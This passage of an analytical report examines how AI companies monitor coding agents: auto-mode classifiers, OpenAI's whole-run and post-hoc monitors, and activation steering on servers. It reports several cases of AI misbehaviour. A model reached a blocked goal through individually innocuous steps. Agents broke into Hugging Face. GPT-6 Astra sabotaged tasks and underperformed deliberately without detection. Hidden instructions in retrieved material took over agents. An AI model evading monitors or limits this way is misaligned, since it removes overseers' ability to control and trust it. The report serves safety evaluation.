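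The last row comes from an independent stress test with 128 scenarios, summarized in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky actions never reached the classifier because they took a form that auto mode doesn't check. The figure is second-hand, and because the scenarios were meant to be hard, it doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. But it shows that a classifier's error rate on the calls it checks can be much lower than the whole system's.

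### Monitoring whole runs at OpenAI

Checking calls one by one can miss harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used only inside the company, that could work alone for very long periods. When blocked by a restriction, it often kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one case, it reached a blocked goal without setting off a security check by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own.

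OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole run so far for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or the system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and decides whether it should continue.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were of low severity. It gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or number of cases. The replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's output varies and OpenAI could not reconstruct the conditions exactly.

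OpenAI observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because OpenAI had also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. OpenAI later adjusted the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests the first version raised too many false alarms.

Another OpenAI monitor reviews the work of internal coding agents only after they have acted. According to IT Brief Australia, it covered tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many caused by OpenAI's own tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this comparison doesn't show how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

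A monitor also protects only the work it covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wrote in August that its monitoring had until then focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their training runs, which it had considered the highest risks. It has since extended monitoring to other work. Human reviewers could not easily have covered that work instead. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that one researcher, in an analysis of the break-in, said agents produce too much activity for people to monitor realistically without more AI.

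### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning becomes weaker if the agent writes down less of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected by the company's internal monitors. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without detection.

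OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. They show what Astra can do when told to evade monitors, but not how often it does so in ordinary work. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as saying that full-context monitorability also fell at most response lengths, so the problem may not be limited to monitors that read only the reasoning. OpenAI had earlier called its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

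The cause is in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs some of its layers repeatedly, so that part of its reasoning never appears in words. Recurrent depth is unrelated to the recurrent layers in a hybrid model. OpenAI researchers said the resulting alarm was unwarranted and that the company had limited the use of this design. According to Axios, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often but that the company did not intend this.

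OpenAI's broadest reported monitoring of agents is also on Astra. The company monitors all outside customers' use of the model with tools, and says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost". According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the corresponding system inside the company alerts employees, who can stop the work, so the person who decides what to do after an alarm may not be the user.

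Weaker monitoring also makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags came from a monitor that uses the reasoning, their number depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. A fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% would also halve the number of flags, even if behaviour did not change.

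### Missing comparison groups

Companies rarely publish comparisons of similar agents with and without a monitor. Anthropic comes close with an analysis of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

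Both groups had some form of oversight, and the users had chosen their mode. Which sessions were flagged could also produce such a difference by itself. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, 6 of them harmful, and the safety systems flag all 6 along with many harmless ones. If they flag 95 sessions in total with manual approval and 250 with auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harmful sessions are equally common in both modes. Anthropic would have to publish the number of flagged and unflagged sessions in each mode to rule this out.

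A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs includes agents without a monitor. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to take over each agent with instructions hidden in retrieved material. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% succeeded in a mode that reviews the agent's actions. The success rate was more than two thirds lower with review, though the two modes may differ in other ways. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the review.

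For Anthropic's own models, no attack succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test could hardly show what the monitor added. In both cases, the test measures resistance to attackers and does not measure whether an agent respects its user's limits when nobody is trying to mislead it.

Neither company reports how monitoring changes the number or quality of an agent's questions. Anthropic says that after a block, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user, but gives no figures for either. The total number of blocked calls doesn't show whether an agent has become more deferential in its behaviour, often asking the user after a block instead of simply trying the next option.

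### Steering on a production server

A monitor of tool calls can run outside the model, but steering has to change activations as the model computes them. The operator therefore needs access to the right layer inside the serving software. A large model may also be split across several graphics cards, and a server usually processes many users' requests together, so the software has to add each vector to the right tokens of the right request.

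Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system that records or steers activations during ordinary generation in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, spread over four graphics cards. It keeps using the KV cache and doesn't run the model a second time. Recording one type of activation from all 80 layers of the largest model takes about 2 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens, so a probe that needs only one layer would take about 25 megabytes.

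Their tests show that this kind of access is feasible, but they don't show that steering helps an agent. They measured steering on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, including questions about accepting correction. The speed figures for the different models are also uncertain, because the table's caption still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results.

Decode-only steering is easier to add to an existing service than steering the scaffold, because of caching. Many requests to an agent begin with the same long scaffold, so a server can store its results for the scaffold and reuse them. If the operator steers the scaffold, the keys and values above the steered layer change, and the server needs a separate stored copy for each combination of vector and strength. Decode-only steering can start from the shared copy, but it had no detectable effect in Yap's experiment.

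Google DeepMind's probes show that a provider can read activations in a live service. Anthropic's accounts of auto mode and OpenAI's July and September posts on long-running models and Astra describe training, classifiers, warnings and pauses. But none of them mentions steering a live agent's activations.
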